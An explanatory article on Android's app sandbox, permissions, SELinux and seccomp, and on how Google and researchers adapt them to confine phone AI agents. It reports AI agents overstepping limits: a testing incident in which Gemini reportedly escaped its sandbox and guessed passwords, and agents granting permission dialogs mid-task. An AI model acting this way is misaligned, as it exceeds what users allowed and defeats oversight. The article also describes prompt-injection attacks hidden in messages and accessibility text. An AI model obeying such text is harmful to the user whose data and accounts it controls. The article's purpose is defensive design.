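# Android's app sandbox and permissions as a model for limiting what AI agents can do on a device, and why kernel compromise defeats it

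## The kernel, the sandbox and the phone agent

Android runs every app in a sandbox, which keeps the app away from other apps' data and most of the system. An app also needs permission to use sensitive things such as the microphone or the contact list. Google built these limits for apps, but engineers have begun to adapt them to the AI agents now on phones, which read the screen, open apps and tap buttons on the user's behalf. Security researchers disagree about how well the limits suit agents. Another question is how much protection they offer if an attacker takes over the kernel, the core of the operating system, which enforces them.

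### How a phone keeps programs apart

A program is a list of instructions in storage. When a user taps the icon of a photo app, the phone loads the app's program into memory and runs it. The running copy is a process, and it has its own memory that other processes cannot normally read. If the user then picks a picture to edit, the process cannot open the file itself, because only the kernel directly controls memory, files and devices. The process has to send the kernel a request, known as a system call, to open the file for reading. The kernel identifies the app by its Linux user ID, which is different for each app, checks whether that app may read the file, and then either opens it or returns an error. The photo app would get an error if it requested a file in a banking app's private folder.

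The processor prevents a process from bypassing the kernel. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple version of this arrangement. The processor holds a "privileged state bit", and a program can change which parts of memory are accessible only while that bit is on. One program, called the supervisor, runs with the bit on. An ordinary program can turn it on only through an instruction that simultaneously hands control to the supervisor at an entry point fixed in advance. Phone kernels are much larger than that supervisor, but system calls still follow this pattern.

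The Linux kernel enforces Android's app sandbox. According to Google's *Application Sandbox*, apps by default cannot interact with each other and have only limited access to the operating system, and the sandbox covers all the software above the kernel. Since Android 8, a filter has also restricted which system calls an app can make. Google says that breaking out of the sandbox on a properly configured device generally requires compromising the kernel. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same dependence in their small model. There, the supervisor keeps the table of who may use which memory inside its own protected memory, so the mechanism protects itself. If the supervisor goes wrong, an ordinary program can gain the supervisor's powers.

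Linux also has an account with full authority, called root. Root is exempt from file ownership checks, so a process running as root can read every app's private folder unless another rule forbids it, such as those in Android's SELinux policy. Phones normally ship without root access for the user or apps, and gaining it is called rooting the phone. An attacker who controls the kernel has more power than a root process, which the kernel can still refuse, because the attacker can change the checks themselves or give root to any process.

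The principle of least privilege is the standard guide to how much access a sandbox should allow. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A photo app, for example, should have access to pictures but not contacts. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, more than from attacks. The principle also leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Two related principles from their list of eight require a system to refuse access unless a rule grants it and to check every access to every object.

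Least privilege depends on somebody knowing what the job requires. The developer of a photo app knows this roughly in advance, but with an assistant that takes any request in plain language, nobody knows until the request arrives.

### What a phone agent does

A phone agent uses a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, to read a phone's screen or call functions that apps offer, and to act for the user. Google's examples include ordering tea from a favourite café, booking a ride to the airport and reordering last week's groceries. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes Android as changing from a launchpad for apps into a "task orchestrator" through which agents such as Google's Gemini carry out tasks across apps and web services.

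Most phone agents work in a loop of observing, choosing and acting. Google's *Computer use*, a developer guide to the screen-operating tool in the Gemini models, divides the loop into four steps. Say the user wants dark mode switched on:

1. The agent's software sends the model the request and a screenshot.
2. The model returns a proposed action, for example a click at a certain point, together with a short statement of what the click is for.
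3. The software converts the coordinates to the real screen and performs the click.
4. It takes a new screenshot and sends that back, and the model proposes the next action.

The loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* (Schmid, 2026) shows developers how to run the loop on an emulator, a simulated phone on a computer.

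The model in this loop only proposes actions, and ordinary software performs them, so a check can be placed between the two. In Google's tool, a separate safety system can already mark a proposed action as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked. But that check is part of the agent's own software, and the developer has to write the code that enforces it. A limit in the operating system would hold even if the developer got this wrong.

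Most phone agents also rely on a model in the cloud, although some run entirely on the phone (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Android's kernel can therefore confine the process that takes the screenshots and delivers the taps, but it cannot confine the remote model whose output determines those taps. Using a remote model also adds delay. *Mind the Gap*, the paper by Qian, Qian and colleagues, reports that six open-source agents took between 4 and 15 seconds to act after observing the screen, which can change in the meantime. In one of the paper's illustrations, a call comes in as an agent is about to send a message, and the agent's tap answers the phone.

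### Where an agent's power over other apps comes from

An ordinary app could not run this loop on other apps, because the sandbox normally stops it from reading their screens or pressing their buttons. An agent needs extra access, which can come from an accessibility service, the developer debugging connection, or privileges that the phone's maker gives to a preinstalled assistant.

An accessibility service is an app that helps people with disabilities use the phone, such as a screen reader that speaks text aloud. Google's *Create an accessibility service* explains that it can inspect what is on the screen, click buttons in other apps, make swipes and press Back. That is nearly everything an agent needs, and many third-party agents work this way. Google Play, Google's app store, now prohibits most of them from doing so. Under Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, an app may use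 accessibility functions to automate a fixed script that a human wrote, but not to initiate, plan and execute actions autonomously. Verified tools for disabled people are exempt, but general voice assistants do not qualify. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* (2025) gives the reasons for the restriction, which are that such apps can change settings without permission and get around Android's privacy controls. Google presented the wording, in effect since January 28, 2026, as a clarification of existing rules. The restriction is a store rule, and the kernel does not enforce it.

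Developers use the debugging connection, the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), to send commands to a phone from a computer. It can install apps, copy files and open a command shell on the device. According to Google's *Android Debug Bridge (adb)*, the user has to switch on a hidden developer setting, unlock the phone and accept a dialog before a computer can use it over a cable. This makes ADB the most awkward route to set up, but an agent that uses it doesn't need to look at the screen. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compares general coding agents, which control the phone with text commands alone, with agents that tap and swipe, and points out that ADB gives access to notification logs, battery history and background processes that never appear on any screen.

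Finally, the phone's maker can give a preinstalled assistant privileges that downloaded apps do not get. Google's framework for this is Computer Control. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, the assistant can operate chosen apps on a virtual display once the user has agreed.

None of these routes technically breaks the sandbox. The kernel still blocks the agent's process from accessing the banking app's private files, but the agent may well read the balance off the screen.

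### Prompt injection and the three threats

An agent that reads screens will read text that strangers wrote. Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and worded so that the agent takes it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, defines indirect prompt injection as instructions inside content that the agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page. The news site The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the screening system to approve the candidate for interview. On a phone, the text could be in a message, a notification or another app, and it may be invisible to the user. *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of agents that use Android's accessibility facility, includes attacks whose text is only in the hidden descriptions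 that apps supply for screen readers.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because of how language models work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a model does not inherently distinguish between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prioritize its real instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for attacks, but none of these makes the distinction inherent to the model. Google's computer-use tool can scan screenshots for hidden instructions if developers turn the scan on. Google advises that cleaning up the text that goes into prompts helps but does not replace running the agent in a secure environment, such as a virtual machine or container.

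Prompt injection is one of three threats that a scheme for confining agents may have to counter, and a defence against one can be useless against another.

The oldest threat is a malicious app that the user installs and that tries to reach other apps' data or functions. Android's sandbox exists to stop this. An agent on the same phone gives such an app a new way to try, because the agent can do things the app cannot. Qian and colleagues built an app with no dangerous permissions (Android's term for those that guard sensitive data and functions) and got all six agents to perform operations for it, such as sending text messages.

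An attacker can also mislead the agent using only text that it reads. In this case, the phone may hold no malicious code, the agent's software is genuine, and the user has approved its permissions.

An agent can also err or misbehave when there is no attacker, and a prompt injection filter does not prevent that. The tap that answers a phone call is a small example. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) raises a more serious one, in which agents meet legitimate permission dialogs in the middle of a task and may grant more than they should. In *Google's Gemini went rogue and breached three companies*, Bonggolto (2026) reported misbehaviour well beyond clumsiness, saying that Gemini had escaped its sandbox and guessed passwords. That happened in testing, not on anyone's phone, but it means that designers cannot assume a model will stay within its task just because nobody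 is attacking it.

### Three views of the design

One view is that Android's design suits agents, and that the operating system should give an agent an identity and a short list of permissions, then enforce limits that hold whatever the model outputs. *AOHP* (2026), which presents an open-source system for running agents at the operating-system level, also takes this view. It argues that outside content can hijack an agent, so the system has to control the agent's data, authority and actions and cannot rely on the model alone to resist.

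Others think an agent is too unlike an app for this to work. An app mostly handles its own data, while an agent is useful because it works across apps. Qian and colleagues see a fundamental conflict between such agents and Android's strict sandboxing. On this view, permissions that let an agent do its work also let it do most of the harm it could do.

The remaining view is that any such scheme fails once an attacker compromises the kernel, since every limit on apps and agents depends on the kernel to enforce it. Proponents of this view conclude that whatever really matters needs protection that operates below the kernel.

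Someone who wants to confine agents like apps can accept that a compromised kernel voids the limits, and disagree only about how likely a compromise is. Much of the dispute is about facts. Permission prompts protect the user only if whoever answers them answers sensibly, and when a phone runs an agent, that may be the user or the agent itself. Whether agents are too unlike apps to be confined the same way depends largely on how much harm an agent can do with permissions it rightly holds. The argument from the kernel depends on how often attackers have broken Android's kernel, and on whether an agent that mostly taps and types could reach a kernel flaw. It also depends on how much a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the kernel and separates virtual machines from one another, can still protect after the kernel is compromised.

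## How Android confines an app

A program on a desktop computer traditionally runs with all the authority of the person who started it. Android apps don't, and Google (2019) stressed in its principles for Android's security that apps are not fully authorized agents for the user. Several components check an app's requests, each against its own stored values. Google added some of these checks long after Android's first release because the older ones had left gaps.

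### The consent of three parties

*The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2021) calls the general rule multi-party consent. An action should go ahead only if the user, the developer and the platform all agree. The platform is Android itself, including the kernel and the system services.

When a user shares a picture from a photo app to a chat app, the user consents by choosing the chat app in the share dialog. The photo app's developer has consented by writing code that offers the picture, and the chat app's developer by writing code that accepts it. The platform passes the picture to the chat app and stops the app from reaching anything else by the same route.

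Where data is stored mostly determines who controls it. The user controls files in shared storage, an app controls its own private folder, and the platform controls system records such as the list of granted permissions. A user therefore cannot give a photo app access to a banking app's private folder, because the banking app's developer has not agreed. This takes some power away from users, but Mayrhofer and colleagues argue that it also protects them, since nobody can trick a user into giving away access that the user doesn't have. They contrast this with desktop ransomware, which often needs no security flaw because it only rewrites files that the logged-in user is allowed to change.

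"Consent" here is a technical term with no legal meaning. Apps express it mainly by setting the access rights on their own files, users by granting permissions, and the platform by imposing the SELinux policy.

The platform's role is awkward because it is one of the three parties and also enforces the decisions of the other two. Mayrhofer and colleagues concede that the platform has too much power if viewed as a single entity, but they argue that it consists of many components that limit one another. For example, the kernel's policy prevents a media decoder from opening a file by itself. They admit that some components still have more power than this ideal allows. They also say that the model grew out of practical experience and has exceptions, such as device backup.

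### A user ID for every app

Linux uses user IDs (UIDs) to separate people who share a computer, and Android uses them to separate apps. When a user installs an app, Android assigns it a number between 10000 and 19999. To keep accounts on a shared device separate, Android calculates the UID as 100,000 times the account's number plus the app's number. App 10123 runs as UID 10123 for the main user, whose account is number 0, and as UID 1010123 for account 10.

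The app's processes run under this UID, which also owns the files in the app's private folder. The kernel stores the owner's UID with each file, along with a few bits that set what the owner, the owner's group and everyone else may do. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the process's UID with the owner's and applies the matching bits. The check is the same whatever programming language the developer used.

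This scheme is weak because a file's owner can change its permission bits. An app's folder originally had the default mode 751, which let other apps pass through it to any file inside that was open to everyone. Android 6 introduced the mode 700 for newer apps, which shuts out everyone but the owner, but developers could still override it. Google warns that some apps made their data readable by every other app, which leaked information and made those apps a favourite target for malware. The bits also cannot open a file to just one other app, so a developer who wanted to share with a single partner might open the file to all.

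Another weakness was that file ownership could not confine the system's own background services that ran as root. In *Security Enhanced (SE) Android*, Stephen Smalley and Robert Craig of the US National Security Agency wrote that a flaw in any one of these services was "fatal to the security of the device".

The file system also has to record which app owns each file. Memory cards often use the old FAT format, which has no field for an owner, so Android gave each app a folder named after it and treated the app as the owner of everything inside. Despite such gaps, Mayrhofer and colleagues describe the UID as the main mechanism that separates apps from each other.

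### How a service knows which app is calling

To get the phone's location or a list of contacts, an app sends a request to another process through Binder, Android's channel for calls between processes. Binder includes a kernel driver, which at first lets an app contact only a directory of services. The app can call anything else only after another process has passed it a reference, which the kernel tracks.

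The receiving service must identify the caller without relying on the app's own claim, so the Binder driver attaches the sender's UID to each request, using the kernel's records. The driver had been taking the UID from the main thread of the process that originally opened Binder. In *binder*, Horn (2026), a Google engineer, called this "not clean" and proposed taking the UID from whichever thread is sending the request. The app can't choose the UID in either version.

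The service then decides whether to comply. The Android Open Source Project's *Android permissions for system developers* explains that the receiving service has to make the check because no app code can be trusted. An attacker who writes an app can leave out any check inside it. The drawback is that every service needs its own check, and if a developer forgets to add one, any app that can call the service can use it. The UID also identifies only the app that sent the request, not who or what prompted the app to send it.

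### Permissions and their protection levels

Most of these services base their decision on permissions. An app requests permissions by listing them in its manifest, a file packaged with the app. Whoever defines a permission also gives it a protection level, which determines how an app can get that permission.

| Protection level | How an app gets the permission | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Automatically, at installation | Using the internet |
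| Dangerous | The user grants it in a prompt | Reading the phone's location |
| Signature | Automatically, if the developer signed the app with the same key as the component that defined the permission | Configuring network interfaces |

Every app that asks for a normal permission gets it, but these permissions are still useful because they make it easy to list all the apps that can, say, send data to the internet. Android controls some other access more strictly. To let an app read every notification, the user has to switch the access on by hand in the settings. Android grants other permissions only to preinstalled apps that the phone's manufacturer has put on a list.

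In most permission checks, the kernel only supplies the caller's UID. Internet access is an exception. Apps reach the network through system calls, with no service in between, so the kernel itself blocks apps that lack the permission.

Before Android 6 (2015), users saw an app's list of dangerous permissions when they installed it and had to accept them all or go without the app. Google dropped this approach after research had shown that users were not equipped to make the decision during installation. Since Android 6, an app has to ask for these permissions, now called runtime permissions, while it is running, and the user can refuse and still keep the app. Android 10 added a third option for location, which allows access only while the app is in use. Android 11 extended that option to the camera and microphone and added one-time permissions. Android 11 can also withdraw permissions from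 apps that the user hasn't opened for a long time.

The Android Open Source Project says permission prompts are meant as confirmations rather than choices. An app should ask for a permission when the reason is obvious, such as requesting the user's location after they press a button to find the nearest cash machine. If the user denies a request too often, Android starts refusing it automatically without showing the prompt.

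Android grants some permissions without prompting the user. It sorts permissions into groups, and once the user has granted an app one permission in a group, the app can get the others by requesting them. Android also grants some permissions in advance to apps such as the default messaging app, so that basic functions work from the start. Developers can sometimes avoid needing a permission. For example, Android's contact picker lets the user share a single contact without giving the app access to the rest.

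### A policy that apps and users cannot change

File ownership has two weaknesses, since owners can be careless and root is exempt. SELinux addresses both by labeling every process and file. A policy lists what processes with one label may do to things with another, and the kernel refuses anything not on the list, even for root. A file's owner cannot override the policy.

Smalley and Craig had to adapt SELinux before it was of much use on Android. SELinux didn't cover Binder, so two apps could have used it to communicate without any check. They added checks to the Binder driver so that the policy also controls which processes can call each other. However, much of the sharing between apps goes through a central system process. The kernel can detect that an app is calling that process, but not whether the app is requesting the time zone or the user's contacts. SELinux therefore couldn't replace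 permissions, which the services still have to check themselves.

Android adopted SELinux in stages, according to Smalley (2014). The NSA team released its version in January 2012. Android 4.3, released in July 2013, only logged violations, so engineers could correct the policy before it broke anything. Android 4.4, released that October, enforced the policy on four important system processes. Android 5 extended enforcement to everything, covering more than 60 domains, according to the Android Open Source Project. A domain is a label for a process or group of processes that the policy treats alike.

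Google writes the core of the policy, and phone makers add rules for their own hardware. The Android Open Source Project's *security features*, part of the requirements for compatible devices, requires phone makers to enforce SELinux in every domain and keep all of Google's "neverallow" rules, which define what no policy may permit. If a manufacturer's additions conflict with one of these rules, the policy does not compile. One such rule in *untrusted app*, the project's policy file for ordinary apps, prevents them from registering system services, so a downloaded app cannot pose as one.

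Until Android 9, however, SELinux did little to separate apps from one another. All downloaded apps ran under the same label, so the policy restricted their access to the system, but only their UIDs separated them from each other. If a developer made a file accessible to everyone, SELinux didn't stop other apps from accessing it.

*Enforce per-app data protections for targetSdk 28+* (Vander Stoep, 2017) closed this gap in Android 9. Each app that targets SDK 28 or later gets its own set of numbered categories, which Android derives from the app's UID. The categories become part of the label on the app's processes and private files. To open a private file, a process must have all the categories that the file has. Another app lacks some of them, so the kernel denies it access even if the file's permission bits would allow it.

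A "newer" app is one built for Android 9 or later. An older app has categories for the user account only, so it cannot open a newer app's files. But a newer app has every category that an older app's files require, so only the UID check stops it from opening them.

The rule covers opening a file but not reading one that is already open, so an app can still open one of its own files and pass the open file to another app through Binder. Developers can share data with an app of their choice, but can no longer expose it to every app by setting the wrong file permission bits.

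Since the categories come from the UID, both checks start from the same identity, but only the ownership check exempts root.

### The filter on system calls

As Google strengthened these layers, attackers turned to the kernel. They can use a kernel flaw only if an app can reach it through a system call, so Google began to limit the calls apps could make. According to Mayrhofer and colleagues, 59% of the kernel vulnerabilities that apps could reach involved one system call, ioctl, which programs use to send commands to device drivers. Android 6 used SELinux to restrict which of these commands apps could send.

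Android 8's broader filter on system calls uses seccomp, a Linux feature that checks each call before the kernel carries it out. Lawrence (2017), an Android security engineer, wrote that the first version put a single filter into the process from which Android starts every app, so all apps inherited it. The filter allowed every call that Android's standard C library offers, those needed to start the phone, and those that popular apps used in tests. If an app made any other call, the system crashed the app.

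The filter was fairly loose because Google didn't want to break existing apps. It blocked 70 of 364 system calls on 32-bit phones, but only 17 of 271 on 64-bit phones. Some of the blocked calls had played a part in earlier attacks. A later change by Hsieh, *Reland*, moved the filter to the point where each app's process splits off, so that apps and the central system process could have different filters.

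The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that filtering system calls "isn't a sandbox". Filtering reduces the amount of kernel code an attacker can reach. A filter can check which call a program is making and the numbers passed with it, but it cannot follow a pointer to data elsewhere in memory. A program opens a file by passing a pointer to the file's name, so the filter can detect the attempt to open a file but cannot identify which file. The other layers therefore have to control which files an app may open.

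### Two requests from one app

Suppose a phone has a photo app with UID 10123 and a banking app with UID 10145. The photo app needs to read the user's contacts to suggest people to send pictures to. Both apps target Android 9 or later, and the user has one account on the phone.

The contacts are in a database that belongs to another app, the contacts provider. The photo app never opens the database file and has to request the data from the provider.

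1. The photo app asks Android for the contacts permission. The component that handles this, PermissionController, needs to find the permission in the app's manifest. It also consults the stored record of the user's earlier answers, in case the user has already granted the permission or refused it for good. As neither is the case, it shows the prompt. The user taps "Allow", and Android records the grant for UID 10123. Mayrhofer and colleagues, who describe Android 11, say that grants are kept in a central file called packages.xml.
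2. The app sends its query, which begins with a system call to the Binder driver. The seccomp filter looks up the number of the call in its list and lets it through.
3. SELinux compares the label of the photo app's process with the label of the provider's process. The policy contains a rule that lets the first call the second.
4. The Binder driver reads the sender's UID from the kernel's record of the process and attaches 10123 to the query.
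5. The provider takes the UID from the query and asks Android's permission service whether 10123 has the contacts permission. The service finds the grant from step 1. Without it, the app would get an error.
6. A further check reads a switch called an app-op, which exists for each of Android's own runtime permissions. It is set to "allowed", and the provider returns the contacts.

Google added the switch in step 6 mainly for apps written before Android 6, which had no code for handling a refusal and would have crashed. If the user refuses such an app a permission, Android leaves the permission granted but turns the switch off, so the app gets no data and no error. Android also uses the switch to stop sending the location to an app in the background and to record which apps use sensitive data.

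The photo app now tries to open a file in the banking app's private folder, which holds a copy of the user's statements. This time the app makes a system call to open the file without going through a service, and Android shows no prompt. The seccomp filter allows the call because every app needs to open files.

The kernel then checks the folder's owner and mode. The owner is UID 10145 and the mode is 700, so only a process with that UID may enter. The photo app's process has UID 10123, so the kernel returns an error, which normally ends the attempt.

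If the bank's developer had mistakenly opened the folder and file to everyone, this check would succeed, and SELinux would then compare the labels. The folder and file carry categories computed from 10145, while those of the photo app's process are computed from 10123. Because the process doesn't have all the categories it needs, the kernel would refuse the request and log the attempt.

The permission the user granted earlier makes no difference here, because neither check depends on the list of grants. Android has no prompt for allowing the photo app to open the bank's file. The photo app can get a statement only if the bank's developer has built a way to share one, such as a share button, and the user uses it.

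## The case for giving an agent permissions as Android gives them to apps

The kernel blocks a photo app from opening a banking app's file whether the photo app's developer is a thief or mistyped a folder name. People who want to confine agents like apps see this as the main strength of Android's design. An agent might forward a user's messages to a stranger because of a prompt injection, because it misread the screen, or because its training gave it a tendency that nobody noticed. If the agent has no permission to send messages, a check outside the model stops it in all three cases.

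Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) state this idea precisely in *MiniScope*, which presents a system of the same name that sits between an agent and the user's online accounts, such as email and calendar. They analyze its security as a game against an adversary who chooses the agent's language model and can plant malicious data in the accounts, for example by emailing the user. The user then makes requests and decides which permissions to grant. They call the system secure if the user's current permissions allow every call that an account carries out. Since the adversary picks the model, this guarantee can't depend on the model behaving well.

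The guarantee is also narrow. The agent can't do more than the user has permitted, but it may still do something the user didn't want. The guarantee's value depends on keeping permissions to a minimum, so the agent should start with none and get more only when a task needs them.

An assistant's job changes with every request, so the solution is to set its permissions when the request arrives. Android sets them roughly, by having the assistant name the apps it needs to use, while MiniScope sets them in more detail by calculating them from the agent's plan.

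The alternatives have their own problems. Security experts can write rules for an agent by hand, but Zhu and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of skill and that rules written in advance often don't fit the agent's tasks. Other researchers have a second language model write the rules for each task. This is more flexible, but the second model can also hallucinate or be manipulated by an attack, and telling it to apply least privilege doesn't guarantee that it will.

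### A Computer Control session

Suppose a user asks a phone's preinstalled assistant to find out which of two grocery apps sells a certain coffee for less and to order it there. According to Google, a Computer Control session works as follows:

1. The assistant asks Android for a session and names the two grocery apps as its targets. It needs a privileged permission called ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL to do this. It can name up to six apps, which it uses one after another, and Android allows only one active session at a time.
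2. Android shows the user a dialog asking whether the assistant may automate these apps. The request itself triggers the dialog, so the assistant can't leave it out.
3. If the user agrees, Android runs the apps on a virtual device, much as if the phone were casting them to another screen. The assistant opens an app, takes screenshots, and sends taps, swipes and text. The apps work with the data they already have on the phone.
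4. The assistant can hand control back to the user, for example to confirm the order. The user can also ask to take over.

The privileged permission stops most attackers at the first step. A developer who writes as utzcoz analyzed Android's source code in March 2026 and found that Android restricts this permission to apps signed with keys it recognizes. The user cannot grant it, just as they cannot grant access to a banking app's private folder, so an attacker cannot get it by tricking the user.

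The code also protects the session itself. The consent dialog ignores taps that another app may have tricked the user into making. A session can't start while the phone is locked, and it ends if the assistant's process dies. In a strict mode, which developers could still switch on or off in March, only the target apps can open on the virtual display. In either mode, Android blocks PermissionController, the component that shows permission prompts, from opening there. If a grocery app asks for the user's location during the task, the assistant can't tap "Allow" on the virtual display.

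The code that utzcoz examined allowed five sessions at once, whereas Google's documentation sets the limit at one.

Some safeguards depend on the assistant, not on Android. Google promises in *Android's Agentic Future* that Gemini can access only the apps the user allows, and that it is designed to ask for confirmation before making a purchase. Android's session rules support the first promise. The second depends on Gemini, because the documentation describes the handover as something an assistant can do, and no step requires Android to stop the final tap. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026), the assistant looked up rides to the airport, added groceries to a basket and repeated an old coffee order, and it left the final payment to the user. This is good evidence of how Gemini normally behaves, but someone who wants limits that hold regardless of the model would want Android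 to check payments too.

Google (2026) announced Computer Control in February as an early preview on the Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones. It covered selected food delivery, grocery and ride apps in the United States and Korea. Singh reports that by late November it was available on the Pixel 11 series and a handful of recent Samsung phones, and that a November update had brought it to the Pixel 10 series in India, Japan and the UK as well as the United States. Users saw a small pop-up asking for permission the first time Gemini tried to use each app.

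Employers can impose further limits. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* explains that the framework prevents automation inside a work profile, the separate area of a phone that holds an employer's apps and data. On phones that an employer fully manages, and in the personal profile of some company-owned phones, an administrator can turn automation off. These limits also hold whatever the model outputs, and the user can't waive them.

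### Functions that apps offer to agents

During a Computer Control session, the assistant sees whatever the target app puts on the screen and can press any button there. AppFunctions, Android's other interface for agents, can give it much less access. An app's developer writes named functions with set inputs and outputs, and the agent calls them without opening the app. In an example that utzcoz takes from Google, a user asks Gemini for pictures of a cat from Samsung Gallery. Gemini finds and calls the right function, then shows the pictures in its own window. Gemini can't delete a picture this way unless the gallery's developer has offered a function for that.

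AppFunctions fits the rule of multi-party consent better than Computer Control does. The developer consents by writing the function, the user by giving the agent access, and the platform by checking the call. With Computer Control, the assistant can start once the user consents, without any action by the target app's developer. Google tells developers that they are "fully in control" when they use AppFunctions, but that the preinstalled assistant is in control when it operates the screen.

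According to utzcoz, when an agent calls a function, a system service makes several checks before contacting the target app. It first confirms that the caller's UID matches the app the caller claims to be. It then checks any policy set by an employer, whether the agent has access to the target app, and whether the function is switched on. Android can therefore identify agents by the same UIDs it uses to separate ordinary apps from each other.

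Android stores access separately for each pair of agent and app. If a user lets an assistant call functions in the gallery, that permission doesn't extend to the calendar or to a second assistant. The user's choice overrides settings from other sources, such as an administrator.

This falls short of the ideal in two ways. First, Android can come with some pairs already approved, so an agent may start with some access, which it keeps unless someone withdraws it. Second, access covers the whole app, not individual functions. If a calendar app has separate functions for listing and deleting events, an agent with access to the app can call both. The developer can switch off a function, but the access settings that utzcoz describes don't let the user permit one and refuse the other.

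Gemini can also work through connected apps, which link it directly to a service without using the screen. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini uses screen automation only when it can't use a connected app. This order helps limit access, since a link built for certain actions usually exposes less than a whole screen.

### Records of what an agent did

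Permissions are easier to correct if users can see how agents have used them. For AppFunctions, utzcoz found a database that records which agent called which app, when and for how long, and whether the call came from a direct request or a scheduled task. It can also store a link to the original conversation. Android keeps these records for seven days. They have no field for the function's name, so a user could learn that an assistant had called the calendar app but not whether it had read an event or deleted one.

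Google has been building a simpler view of this for ordinary users. In *Android's Agentic Future*, it announced that Android's Privacy Dashboard would soon show which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. The news site 9to5Google found updated labels for such a monitor in a beta of Android 17's first interim update, with "Agent activity" changed to "AI assistant activity".

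A beta of the second interim update added a page for the agents themselves to the privacy settings. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*, found the page in August. It was meant to list agents that can get information from apps or act in them, but the list was still empty. They also reported that the new Privacy Dashboard was not out yet. Google released the finished update for Pixel phones on November 10 (Tim, 2026, *Android 17 QPR2 Released for Pixel Devices!*), but it's unclear whether it included the agents page.

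Users have more information while a task is running, because they can watch Gemini work in a live view. If they leave that view, a notification they can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen.

### Closing the wider route

These limits would achieve little if an agent could avoid them by using an accessibility service, which isn't limited to a few apps named for a particular task. Google Play's ban on most agents that use these services supports the case for Computer Control, because it discourages agents from relying on broad access that Google designed for a different purpose.

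Android has begun to treat screen automation as a separate kind of access. In a beta of Android 16's third interim update, 9to5Google found a "Screen automation" page in the settings for special app access. It listed only the Google app, which runs Gemini. Google has also explored giving agents more power. *Android's most powerful app permission* (Vargas, 2026) describes an unfinished permission that could let trusted apps control the screen even while the phone is locked, with a clearer warning for users.

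The tighter rules put independent developers at a disadvantage. Only a preinstalled assistant can use Computer Control, and utzcoz found that AppFunctions accepts only agents on an approved list, which can be updated after the phone is sold. A user can add an agent through the debugging connection, but few people will do that. An independent developer may therefore lose the accessibility route without gaining either of the new ones. Google says it wants an open platform where other developers can build agents too, but so far Android reduces the risk partly by restricting who can build them.

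### The smallest set of permissions for a task

Naming the apps an agent may use for a task still leaves it with wide powers inside each app. MiniScope tries to narrow these powers for agents that work through online services. It relies on OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to an online account without sharing their password. The service divides this access into named permissions called scopes. Each scope covers certain operations, called methods, such as listing events or deleting an email.

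MiniScope first arranges a service's scopes by breadth, placing one scope above another if it allows all the same methods and more. Scope names are a poor guide to breadth. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the one for reading only the events a user owns, but it allows fewer methods.

When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, by solving an integer linear program, a type of optimization problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers. Let $V$ be the set of all scopes, and let $x_v$ be 1 if MiniScope selects scope $v$ and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope minimizes

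$$\sum_{v \in V} \text{cost}(v) \cdot x_v$$

subject to the condition that, for every call $i$ in the plan,

$$\sum_{v:\ \text{subtree}(v) \cap S_i \neq \emptyset} x_v \geq 1$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of scopes that permit call $i$, and $\text{subtree}(v)$ is scope $v$ and all the narrower scopes below it. The condition means that each call must have at least one selected scope that permits it. Zhu and colleagues base the cost of a scope on the number of methods it permits.

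Take an invented calendar service with ten methods and three scopes:

| Scope | Methods it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar settings | Read the time zone, change the time zone, rename the calendar | 3 |
| View events | List events, open an event, search events, read the time zone | 4 |
| Full access | All of these methods and four others | 10 |

Suppose a user asks what is on the calendar tomorrow, and the agent plans to read the time zone and then list the events. The "Calendar settings", "View events" and "Full access" scopes all cover the first call, but only the last two cover the second. "View events" has a weight of 4, compared with 7 for "View events" plus "Calendar settings" and 10 for "Full access". MiniScope therefore requests "View events", which has the lowest weight of the options that cover both calls.

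A simpler method would take the narrowest scope for each call and combine them. In this example, it would select "Calendar settings" for the time zone and "View events" for the list, so the agent could also rename the calendar, which the task doesn't require. The problem arises when several unrelated scopes allow the same method, which is common. In the real Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are each allowed by more than one such scope.

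If the user has already granted some scopes, MiniScope sets their $x_v$ to 1 and looks for the lowest-cost addition. For example, if the user has granted "View events" and later asks the agent to rename the calendar, MiniScope requests only "Calendar settings", at an extra cost of 3.

Counting the methods a scope allows is a crude way to measure its risk. If the agent had needed only the time zone, MiniScope would have selected "Calendar settings", which allows 3 methods, over "View events", which allows 4, even though only "Calendar settings" allows changes. Zhu and colleagues leave the choice of measure open, so a developer could give more weight to methods that delete or change things.

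### From the plan to the service

After calculating the scopes, MiniScope prompts the user to grant any that are missing. As on a phone, the user can allow access always, once, or for the current session, or refuse it. The agent then gets a session token in place of the user's real credentials. MiniScope checks each call the agent makes against the permissions attached to the token, and adds the real credentials and passes the call on only if those permissions allow it. A malicious agent therefore gains nothing by submitting a harmless plan and then trying something else.

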